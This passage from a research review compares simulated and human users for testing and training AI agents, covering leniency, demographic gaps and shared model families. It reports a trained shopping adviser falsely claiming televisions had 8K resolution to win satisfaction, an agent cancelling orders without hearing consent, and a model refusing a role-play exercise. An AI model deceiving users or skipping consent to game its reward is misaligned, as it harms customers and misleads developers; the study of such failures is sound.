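By contrast, the agent fails much more often when the simulated customer strays from its goal. Jain and Sandhu found 134 conversations in which the simulated customer stopped too early, accepted something it had been told not to accept, or otherwise abandoned its goal. The agent's pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower in these conversations. People also stray from their goals. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively.

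Part of the gap between people and simulators may therefore come from participants who misread or forgot their instructions. A language model can repeat every detail of the instruction in its prompt, while a participant has to keep someone else's shopping list in mind. If they forget to mention the garden hose, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent fails. Real customers also get confused, but they generally know what they came for. To the extent that role-playing causes these mistakes, the 63.6% understates how well the agent would do with real customers and makes the simulators look easier than they are.

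Weaker models can make an agent fail simply by playing a customer badly, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic. Phan and colleagues found that two small off-the-shelf Qwen3.5 models lowered the agent's success rate to about 48%, well below its rate with people. Zhou and colleagues' four specially trained simulators also produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions. The leniency that models share therefore seems to be a trait of capable assistants.

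### Which people?

How lenient a simulator looks also depends on which people it is meant to represent. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and people in India, Kenya and Nigeria to talk to the GPT-4o agent. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants, compared with 50.0% with the GPT-4o customer on the same 18 tasks. The second figure is exactly 50.0% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The 67.8% for the GPT-4o customer is not comparable with the human result because it comes from a different selection of tasks.

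| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

On average, the GPT-4o customer was no easier for the agent than speakers of Standard American English were, but it overstated the agent's success with AAVE speakers by more than 10 points. The gap in the agent's success between the two US groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers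 were in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that the simulated customer made the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent failed these tasks in all five runs with GPT-4o but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. Because the tasks were chosen for those failures, the success rate could not have fallen in a rerun, and some of the improvement would probably have appeared with a second batch of GPT-4o customers. This selection effect can't explain the drop on tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o but only 39.0% with people, though there were only three such tasks.

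In this study, too, the simulated customers used polite words about twice as often as people did (in 39.2% of messages, against 19.9%), and they asked questions about twice as often. On both measures, GPT-4o differed more from people than the groups of people differed from one another. Conversations had a similar number of turns and messages were of similar length whether GPT-4o or a person played the customer, so a developer who checked only those measures would have missed the differences.

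### Telling the simulator to behave differently

A better prompt might fix the common problem if it were only that models are polite by default. Zhou and colleagues tried a new prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. It told the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Share of customer messages with | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
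|---|---|---|---|
| A polite word | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| An expression of uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| A dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| An emotional word | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Politeness moved towards the human level, and uncertainty overshot it. Emotional language became rarer, although the prompt included an instruction to show frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

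Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. This brought its results closer to those of AAVE speakers and of Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from those of Standard American English speakers and Nigerians. When they instead gave the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the agent's success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% it had with Indian participants. The match within difficulty levels improved, however.

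Models can also exaggerate a behaviour that hand-written instructions ask for. Phan and colleagues cite RealUserSim, whose developers call this directive amplification and say that the exaggeration depends on the underlying model. In an example from Phan and colleagues' own paper, models responded differently to instructions describing a customer who is reluctant to share personal information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, and then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave their details straight away. Phan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter simulator hesitated and then cooperated, while the 9-billion-parameter version, trained by the same procedure, refused to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer.

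Sometimes a model refuses to play the user. In a persuasion exercise that Phan and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 refused, so every agent they tested with it scored zero.

### A common leniency or each model's own quirks?

There is good evidence that different models share two errors when they play users. Assistant models from every company rated conversations differently from people by similar amounts, and none wrote much like people. Agents also tend to succeed more often with capable models as simulated users than with people, although participants' mistakes may account for part of the difference. A developer who replaced a simulator with another company's assistant would probably keep these errors.

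The models are much less alike in how they react to errors, how well they stick to their goals, and how they respond to instructions about behaviour. In Jain and Sandhu's retail tasks, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 58.8% of the time with one simulated customer and 88.6% with another. Changing the simulator can therefore change which situations a policy encounters, but it doesn't necessarily bring those situations closer to what people would do. Zhou and colleagues warn that even agreement among several simulators can't replace a check with people when the claim is about real users.

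A shared blind spot, in the strict sense, means that the simulator is worse at detecting faults typical of models related to it. Neither kind of error fits that definition. The fixed-agent comparisons show no sign of such a blind spot, but they measure task success, which an agent's tiresome habits may not affect. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. They rated the agent almost the same in both sets of conversations.

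All of these experiments tested finished agents. Training could make the differences between simulators matter more, because the policy adapts to the one it trains against. In successful conversations where the simulated customer gave information too early, Jain and Sandhu's agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average, yet it received the same reward. Training on those conversations would reinforce doing less to find out what the customer needs. Jain and Sandhu did not train a policy to test whether this habit would carry over to real customers.

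## Does a policy that satisfies its simulator also satisfy people?

Researchers trained policies against simulated users well before they could use large language models as the simulators, and one of those older experiments shows how heavily a policy can depend on its simulator. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained policies for a spoken restaurant guide. The policy chose the system's next move, such as asking about the price range or naming a restaurant. It earned 20 points for a successful conversation and lost one point for every turn.

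Five policies trained against an agenda-based simulator, a program that uses hand-written rules to keep a stack of things the user still has to say. Another five trained against a small neural network that had learned to write users' sentences from 1,609 recorded conversations. Each policy trained for 4,000 conversations, and the researchers then tested all ten with both simulators.

| Policies trained with | Average success with the rule-based simulator | Average success with the neural simulator |
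|---|---|---|
| Rule-based simulator | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural simulator | 94.0% | 96.6% |

A developer who tested only with the rule-based simulator would have preferred the policies that failed more than half the time with the neural simulator. A shared base model can't explain this drop in performance, because the rule-based simulator had no base model. Some of the drop may come from how the simulators communicated. The rule-based simulator sent its intended meaning directly to the system, while the neural one wrote sentences that a parser had to interpret, so the rule-trained policies had not been exposed to the parser's mistakes during training.

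The difference nearly disappeared with people. Kreyssig and colleagues picked two policies trained with each simulator and collected 250 conversations per policy from paid online workers, who judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The rule-trained policies succeeded 88.5% and 90.0% of the time, and the neural-trained policies 91.8% and 93.4%. Pooling the two policies from each simulator gives a difference of a little over 3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. Cross-simulator evaluation, which tests a policy with simulators it wasn't trained on, had ranked the policies correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between them. Some of the exaggeration comes from how the human test was set up. The researchers chose the best policies for it, and one of the two rule-trained policies had reached 71.5% with the neural simulator. They also gave people only goals that the system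 could meet, whereas simulated users sometimes wanted a restaurant that didn't exist.

Training against recordings of people did not prevent overfitting either. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations, the neural-trained policies' scores rose from 95.4% to 96.6% with their own simulator but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% with the rule-based one. Among the policies trained with each simulator, the one that did best with the other simulator also did better with people.

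### Four simulators made from one Qwen model

Suh and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with language models, changing only the simulator. Every run used the same starting policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the same two judges, one from Qwen and one from Mistral. All four training simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant.

Three of them were role-playing simulators. The simplest wrote all of the user's messages from a prompt. Another started from a real person's opening message, and the last also received a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was a human-trained simulator. The researchers made it by fine-tuning the Qwen assistant on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. For testing only, they made a second human-trained simulator from later WildChat conversations, in which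 people talked to different assistants.

The table gives the judges' scores, rescaled to 0–100. Each row is a simulator used in testing, and each column is a policy.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with role-play and real openings | Trained with role-play and personalities | Trained with the human-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
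| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second human-trained | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because a cooperative simulated user makes any policy look better. In the top row, training with the simple role-playing user raised the policy's score with that same user from 68.5 to 88.5. The policy trained with the human-trained simulator (the "WildChat policy") scored 88.7 with the role-playing user, despite never having trained with it. A developer who tested only with that user would see almost no difference between the two policies. With the second human-trained simulator, which neither policy had trained with, their scores differ by almost 10 points.

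The role-play policy still improved by about 12 points when the human-trained simulators tested it. If those simulators were a good stand-in for people, people should have noticed some improvement too.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online and asked each to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and then talked to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns. At every turn they saw the two replies side by side, picked the better one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of policies, and a tie counted as half a win.

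| Comparison | Win rate of the first policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play policy against untrained policy | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| WildChat policy against untrained policy | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| WildChat policy against simple role-play policy | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

After some 100,000 simulated conversations, the role-play policy's own-simulator score had risen 20 points, but the policy showed no measurable advantage with people. The WildChat policy did better, though its success was modest, since people still preferred the untrained policy about 42% of the time. The design may understate the differences because each conversation continued from the chosen reply. Both policies therefore often had to continue from text the other had written, and neither could steer a conversation from start to finish.

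In their explanations, participants often called the WildChat policy personal and attentive to context, but marked it down when they wanted something short or in a strict format. They liked the role-play policy's complete drafts and tidy structure, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They considered the untrained policy concise and direct, although some thought it lost track of earlier details.

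People did not try the other two role-playing variants. For those, the best evidence is WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the training data. The policy writes the final reply, and a panel of judges, none of them a Qwen model, checks it against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The simple role-play policy beat the untrained policy 55.4% of the time. Adding real openings raised this to 59.9% and adding personalities to 61.3%, while the WildChat policy reached 68.4%. The ranking was the same for a smaller Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion weights.

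Results on WildBench also suggest that the human study used the kind of task where the simulator matters most. The WildChat policy met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the simple role-play policy in creative writing and 10.2 more in editing, but the two didn't differ significantly in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that maths and coding tasks depend mostly on whether the policy can solve the problem, which it learns little about from simulated conversation. People who wanted help with a program might therefore have found the two policies equally good.

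### Were the judges to blame?

The role-play policy may have failed with people because it learned habits that the two judges overrated. The judges scored every cell of the table above, so such habits would raise a policy's score with any simulator. This could explain why the role-play policy improved by 12 points with the human-trained simulators but did not improve with people.

The judges are unlikely to explain the whole failure, because training with the same judges produced a much better policy when the user's messages came from people. In an additional experiment, Suh and colleagues trained another policy without a simulator. They cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the policy write only the next reply, which the same two judges scored. On WildBench, this policy beat the untrained policy 67.9% of the time and the simple role-play policy 63.0% of the time. It was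 level with the WildChat policy, winning 49.3% of the time. This suggests that the simulator's messages are the weak part of role-play training.

WildBench favours the policy trained without a simulator, because that policy was trained on the same task, writing one reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with the five test simulators, the WildChat policy scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. The researchers did not test the simulator-free policy on people, so only model judges have measured its advantage over the role-play policy. Still, a developer who has logs of real conversations and only a role-playing simulator might do better to train without the simulator.

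### Longer conversations and larger simulators

A policy trained with an easy simulator should do worse as a conversation gets longer, because each awkward message takes the conversation further from those in its training. Suh and colleagues tested this by comparing the WildChat policy with the one trained on role-play and real openings. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the difference between the policies was about the same at every length. When the human-trained simulator played the user, both policies scored lower in longer conversations, but the role-play policy's scores fell more steeply. With people, the WildChat policy's win rate also tended to rise in later turns, though there were too few choices at each turn to be sure.

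The role-playing simulators also almost never ended a conversation by themselves, whereas the human-trained one usually predicted correctly whether the person would stop. If the simulated user never leaves, the policy can make up for a poor reply two turns later, but a real person may have left by then.

The researchers trained more policies against simulators of different sizes and compared the policies on WildBench. Making the simulator larger helped only if it had learned from people.

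| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained policy |
|---|---|
| Role-play with personalities, Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personalities, Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personalities, Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Human-trained, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Human-trained, Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Human-trained, Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75.0% |

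The policy from the largest role-playing simulator won 52.3% of its direct comparisons with the policy from the original one, which is within the margin of error. It won 53.3% against the policy from the smaller Qwen3 simulator, slightly outside the margin, so a small benefit from size is possible. Among the human-trained simulators, going from 7 to 14 billion weights made no clear difference, but the policy from the 32-billion simulator won 56.8% of direct comparisons with the policy from the 14-billion one.

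Suh and colleagues suspect that a more capable role-playing model writes more fluent messages without becoming more like the people it imitates. But a larger model trained on human messages can learn their variety better, and the larger human-trained simulators predicted people's words more accurately. Nobody has tested with human participants whether the policy trained against the 32-billion-parameter simulator is better.

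### What this implies about a shared family

The two simulators behind the human study started as the same Qwen model, and the policy was also a Qwen model. The role-play policy failed but the WildChat policy did not, so a shared model family is not enough to make a simulator useless for training.

That leaves open whether the shared model family made either result worse. The role-playing simulator may simply imitate people poorly, in which case it would have been just as unhelpful for training a policy from Meta or Google. Or it may have been particularly bad at noticing the faults of Qwen assistants, and fine-tuning on 269,000 human conversations mostly fixed this. Suh and colleagues' results fit both explanations because they never varied the model family. A simulator from another company, also fine-tuned on human conversations, might have produced a policy that won 65% or 53% of the time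 instead of 58%.

The scaling experiment provides a little evidence on whether relatedness matters. The researchers replaced the Qwen2.5 role-playing simulator with a Qwen3 model of the same size, which was less closely related to the Qwen2.5 policy. The policy trained with the new simulator won 48.2% of its comparisons with the old policy, which is no detectable difference. But both simulators belonged to the Qwen family, and the newer one was also more capable, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of relatedness.

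Participants described the untrained policy as direct and the role-play policy as stiff, so training seems to have added or strengthened the stiffness, perhaps because the simulator or the judges favored it. If the simulator had only missed a fault that the policy started with, as in the invented example of the flawed answer F, people should have found the same fault in the untrained policy. A few remarks about writing style can't settle this, and nobody counted bullet points before and after training.

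Suh and colleagues could have made a more informative comparison with a model they had already trained. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on the same WildChat conversations and measured how well it predicted people's messages. It was close in size to their smallest Qwen simulator, but none of the 16 training runs they list used it.

### The same prompt with a simulator from another company

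Suh and colleagues took the prompt for their role-playing simulator almost unchanged from an earlier project, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), whose policy did please people. That project trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the simulated user and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the judges, so the policy, simulator and that judge came from three different companies.

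Their aim was an assistant that asks useful questions instead of guessing what the user wants. To score one reply, they let the simulator and the policy continue the conversation for a few turns in several different ways, then average the reward of the resulting conversations:

$$R(t) = S(t) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1) + J(t)$$

Here $t$ is a conversation and $S$ measures the quality of what it produced, such as how closely a finished document resembles a reference article. The middle term penalizes the amount of text, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. $J$ is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the conversation was. A question such as "Who will read this?" earns little by itself but can earn a high reward if the answer leads to a better document two turns later.

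In simulated document editing, training raised Claude's rating of the policy's interactivity from 46 to 92 out of 100. Telling the untrained model to ask questions raised the rating only to 62. Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write documents with either the trained policy or an assistant without this training. The trained policy increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

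Wu and colleagues used a simulator from another company and produced a policy that people liked. Suh and colleagues used much the same role-playing prompt with a simulator from the policy's own family, and people didn't prefer the resulting policy to the untrained model. The difference may not come from the simulators, because the policies also differ in size and the rewards differ in ways that could easily explain it. Wu and colleagues penalised long conversations and compared the documents with reference texts, neither of which depends on the simulator's opinion, and they explicitly rewarded interactivity. Suh and colleagues rewarded only a general impression of helpfulness. The human studies also differed, since Wu and colleagues collected satisfaction ratings and working times, while Suh and colleagues asked people to choose between two replies.

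The comparison does rule out the claim that training against a role-playing simulator never helps real users, because Wu and colleagues trained against one and people were happier with the result.

### Does a policy do best with its own simulator?

*Not Every User Says It All* includes a small experiment that tests whether a policy does better with the simulator it trained against. It trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy on retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played the customer for one version, and the larger gpt-oss-120b did so for the other. The researchers then tested each version with both simulated customers on 34 tasks, with three attempts per task.

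| Policy | Success with gpt-oss-20b | Success with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| Trained with 20b, 4 passes through the tasks | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| Trained with 120b, 4 passes | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| Trained with 20b, 8 passes | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Trained with 120b, 8 passes | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four passes, each policy beat the other when tested with the simulator it was trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller simulator and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, this advantage was gone. The policy trained with the larger simulator led by 3 points when tested with the smaller one, and the two policies tied when tested with the larger. The researchers don't treat any of these differences as stable, because each policy came from one training run and a single policy's scores varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of 2.9 to 9.5 points. Both simulators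 came from OpenAI and the policy from Alibaba, so the experiment varies the simulator's size but not whether it shares a model family with the policy.

In their main experiments, the researchers kept gpt-oss-120b as the customer and replaced some of the sentences in its replies with an "inaudible" marker. Removing about 40% of the sentences lowered the trained policy's success on τ²-bench from 53.9% to 41.2%. Training with the deletions in place did not help, as that policy succeeded 39.2% of the time under the same conditions. The two kinds of training also did about equally well on a second set of booking tasks, at 74.6% and 74.8%. Making simulated users harder is therefore not enough to prepare a policy for difficult users. A training method that gives credit to individual turns instead of whole conversations did better on the booking tasks, at 81.5%.

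The deletions also showed that training made the agent more likely to act without seeing the customer's consent. Agents in these tasks should ask for consent before changing an order. When the researchers deleted the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a simulated customer whose messages were left intact, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the shop's database, so waiting for an answer didn't increase the reward if the agent could guess that the answer would be yes. Real customers would probably object to an agent that cancels their order without hearing their reply. The simulator came from another company and no judge model was used, so a policy can learn behavior that people would dislike even without a shared model family or a lenient judge.

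### Satisfied before the parcel arrives

People's own satisfaction can also mislead if they give their opinion before they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping advisers from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Llama 3.1 (70 billion) played the shopper and gave the feedback, so the policy and the simulator both came from Meta.

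The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution. The adviser can see a table with the features of three televisions, and the shopper can't. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the three or none, and the researchers compute how well the purchase served them:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ c_{\min}/c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

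Here $c$ is the price the shopper paid and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any product with the feature. A shopper who pays $1,000 when the cheapest set with the feature costs $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

In the ordinary version of the training, the simulated shopper compared two advisers right after talking to them. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell, eventually below zero. In one conversation, the trained adviser claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The simulated shopper had no way to check the claim, so it reported being satisfied, and the policy's score with its own simulator improved.

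A simulator from another company, or a person, would have been just as easy to deceive. Study participants who rated the adviser at the end of the conversation might well have agreed with the simulator. This also limits what the other human studies can show. The people who compared replies for Suh and colleagues judged a personal statement when they read it, and nobody asked whether it later led to a job or a place on a course.

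Liang and colleagues changed what the shopper knew before giving feedback. In their hindsight simulation, a model first simulates the outcome of the purchase, so the shopper learns whether the television has 8K resolution before comparing the advisers. With the same models, utility now rose during training and ended above zero. In an online study with people, the policies trained this way also gave participants higher utility and satisfaction. As in Suh and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained against a simulator from its own model family served people well once the developers had fixed a weakness in the simulation other than the shared model family.

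They also argue that the policy's own model can safely simulate the outcomes. The model predicts what will happen without reading the conversation, so the adviser can't change the prediction by exaggerating. This argument covers persuasion but not false beliefs that the adviser and the simulator share. Suppose an adviser wrongly believes that a shop accepts returns for 60 days, and the same model simulates the return. The simulated shop gives a refund on day 50, the simulated shopper is pleased, and training doesn't correct the mistake. The television experiment largely avoids this problem because a fixed table, not a model's memory, determines which sets have the feature.

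## How can the effect of a shared base model be told apart from that of a poor simulator?

Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulator may have failed because it came from the same model family as the policy or because it imitated people poorly. A developer could distinguish these explanations by testing four pairings of policy and simulator instead of one. They would take a policy and a simulator from each of two model families, A and B, train each policy against each simulator, and test all four trained policies with people.

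### Four policies and one contrast

For a policy from family $p$ trained against a simulator from family $s$, the simulation gap is

$$G_{ps} = S_{ps} - H_{ps}$$

where $S_{ps}$ is the policy's score with its own simulator and $H_{ps}$ is its score with people, on the same scale. The table gives some invented gaps, in percentage points.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 15 |
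| Policy B | 14 | 21 |

Writing the policy's family first, the shared-family effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(AA + BB) - (AB + BA)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(20+21)-(15+14)\big] = 6$$

The gap averages 17.5 points overall, 20.5 for the two related pairs and 14.5 for the two unrelated ones. In this example, most of the gap would therefore remain if the developer always used a simulator from the other family.

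The formula works because it cancels whatever a policy or a simulator brings to both of its pairings. Suppose that

$$G_{ps} = \mu + a_p + b_s + \gamma\,[p=s]$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $a_p$ is how much policy $p$ adds to the gap whichever simulator trained it, and $b_s$ is how much simulator $s$ adds to the gap for any policy. The bracket is 1 for a related pair and 0 otherwise. Each $a$ and each $b$ appears in the contrast once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave $\gamma$.

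Suppose simulator A were much worse at imitating people, and this added 10 points to both gaps in its column. AA would rise to 30 and BA to 24, but the contrast would still be 6. A developer who trained only policy A would compare AA (30) with AB (15) and attribute 15 points to the shared family. A developer who trained only policy B would compare BB (21) with BA (24) and conclude that a related simulator is slightly safer.

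The answer applies only to the two families tested. If B's developer had trained its models on text from A, the "unrelated" pairs would also be related, and the comparison would understate the effect of a shared base model.

### What has to be held fixed

The cancellation works only if a lenient simulator adds the same number of points to every policy's gap. A lenient simulator may instead overlook a fixed share of each policy's faults. Suppose policy A has 30 points' worth of faults and policy B has 10, and that simulator A overlooks 80% of any policy's faults and simulator B 40%. The gaps for AA, AB, BA and BB are then 24, 12, 8 and 4. The formula gives a shared-family effect of 4 points, although neither simulator treats its own family differently. This false effect equals half the difference between the policies times the difference between the simulators (½ × 20 × 0.4). It disappears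 if the policies are equally faulty or the simulators equally lenient, so the developer should match both as closely as possible. To match the simulators, the developer can fine-tune both base models on the same human conversations, then check that a policy from a third family does about as well with each.

If the simulator also supplies the reward, policy A has a related user and a related judge in one run, and an unrelated user and an unrelated judge in the other. A difference between the two runs could then come from the user's missed complaints, the judge's self-preference, or both. The developer can separate them by using a database check or a judge from a third family in all four runs, so that only the user's messages differ. To measure the judge's effect as well, the developer would run the design once with a judge from A and once with a judge from B, for eight runs in total.

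A shared family can widen the gap, and so mislead the developer, without leaving people worse off. In the first example, all four policies might score 60 with people while their own-simulator scores ranged from 74 to 81. Applying the formula to $H_{ps}$ alone would reveal this. The developer should also test the untrained policies with both simulators and with people, since a related simulator may overrate a policy even before training.

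If people succeed in about 60% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect requires roughly 520 human conversations per policy, or about 2,100 in total, even if the simulated scores contain no error. Each pairing also needs several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce different policies.

### Qwen or GPT-4o as the training user

The policies in one row of the table come from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights against either Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o. It used five environments for training (travel planning, τ-bench tasks, persuasion, story puzzles and number puzzles) and three more only for testing.

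The policies trained with GPT-4o, the unrelated simulator, generally did better. But GPT-4o also played the user in the test, so those policies received an own-simulator score while the others received a cross-simulator score. Qian and colleagues think this match between training and testing is the likely reason for the advantage, and they also consider GPT-4o the stronger simulator. Either explanation would account for the result without any shared blind spot.

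The policies did not come purely from Qwen either, because before reinforcement learning they had learned from about 1,000 successful conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. They may have picked up some of GPT-4o's faults, which makes it harder to say which simulator is related to them.

Changing the simulator also changed the judge in some environments. In the persuasion task, the simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim. A single model call then writes the user's reply and reports the user's new position on a seven-point scale. The reward is the number of steps the user has moved, divided by six, so a move from "Strongly Agree" to "Neutral" earns the policy 0.5. In the number puzzles, no language model plays the user. A program applies a hidden rule to the policy's numbers and checks the answer. Comparing the two training simulators separately in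 each kind of environment could help show whether their messages or their ratings matter more.

Qian and colleagues did test with people, but only the policies trained with Qwen3-32B, and only on two guessing games. In one, the policy has to work out what the user is thinking of. The 4-billion-weight policy succeeded in 61% of 41 tasks with GPT-4o and 78% with people, and the 8-billion-weight policy in 56% and 78%. Both did better with people because people treated the game as cooperative and volunteered hints, while the prompt limited GPT-4o to "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The result counts against the idea that training with a related simulator always leads to disappointing results with people. It doesn't show whether the policies trained with GPT-4o would have done even better.

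### GPT-5.5 or a simulator built on Qwen

Phan and colleagues removed one of these problems by testing with simulators that neither policy had trained with. They trained a Qwen3-8B agent in the same five environments, once against GPT-5.5 and once against MIMESIS-9B, which is built on Qwen3.5. This time, the agent did better after training with the simulator closer to it in model family. Over nine simulated users, the untrained agent averaged 18.5, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10, and the one trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher than the GPT-5.5-trained one with each of the nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

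The two training simulators differ in far more than their base models. To build MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues first trained the Qwen3.5 model to predict what people wrote next, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. They then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations whose participants had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The model learned from these conversations to write a private thought before each message.

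The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. In one of them, the simulator plays a customer-service user with one of the 13 awkward habits that Phan and colleagues had compiled. A third of the scenarios have no assigned habit, so that the simulator doesn't become awkward all the time. The reward for this task is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ scores whether the habit appears, $p$ whether it appears at a suitable moment, $n$ how natural the conversation is, and $c$ whether it fits the scenario. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the habit instead of acting it out. At the start of this stage, the 9-billion-weight model did so in 41% of conversations.

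GPT-5.5 was the judge during this last stage, and GPT-5.6 wrote the list of 13 habits. MIMESIS is therefore built on Qwen's weights, but OpenAI's models partly shaped how it behaves as a user. Its realism comes more from this training than from its base model. Measured against people, its calibration error on τ-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 17.4 for the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. Training an agent against the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B would have helped separate the effect of the base model from that of the human data, but that model was not among the training simulators.

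The test users could also have favoured the agent trained with MIMESIS if they were Qwen models. GPT-5.6, two Claude models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3 make up five of the nine test users and are not Qwen models. The other four are released simulators with 7 or 8 billion weights, and some or all may be built on Qwen. This makes no difference to the result, because the average gain was 3.4 points in both groups.

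The 3.4-point gain is harder to interpret when broken down by environment. The overall score weights each environment by its number of tasks, so each environment's contribution to the gain can be calculated.

| Environment | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying vague requests | 164.9 | 192.9 | 1.11 |
| Number puzzles | 6.3 | 20.5 | 1.10 |
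| Web search questions | 46.2 | 49.4 | 0.40 |
| Persuasion | 30.8 | 38.8 | 0.33 |
| Travel planning | 13.3 | 13.8 | 0.25 |
| τ-bench tasks | 14.1 | 15.6 | 0.23 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind | 56.9 | 57.5 | 0.02 |
| Story puzzles | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0.00 |

Scores for clarifying requests can exceed 100 because the rewards for several good questions add up. The gain in these scores makes sense if MIMESIS withholds information as people do, since the agent would have to learn to ask for it.

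If Phan and colleagues kept the original environment for the number puzzles, a program played the user there in both training and testing. Nearly a third of the gain would then come from tasks that used neither simulator. Training with MIMESIS on other tasks may have taught the agent something general, or one of the two training runs may have gone better by chance. Consistent results across nine test users can't show which explanation is right, because all nine tested the same two trained agents.

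Changing the training method affected the agent's average score almost as much as changing the simulator did. With MIMESIS still simulating the user, an alternative method called InfoPO produced an agent that averaged 26.7, barely above the one trained with GPT-5.5. Adding the coaching notes to the ordinary method raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1.

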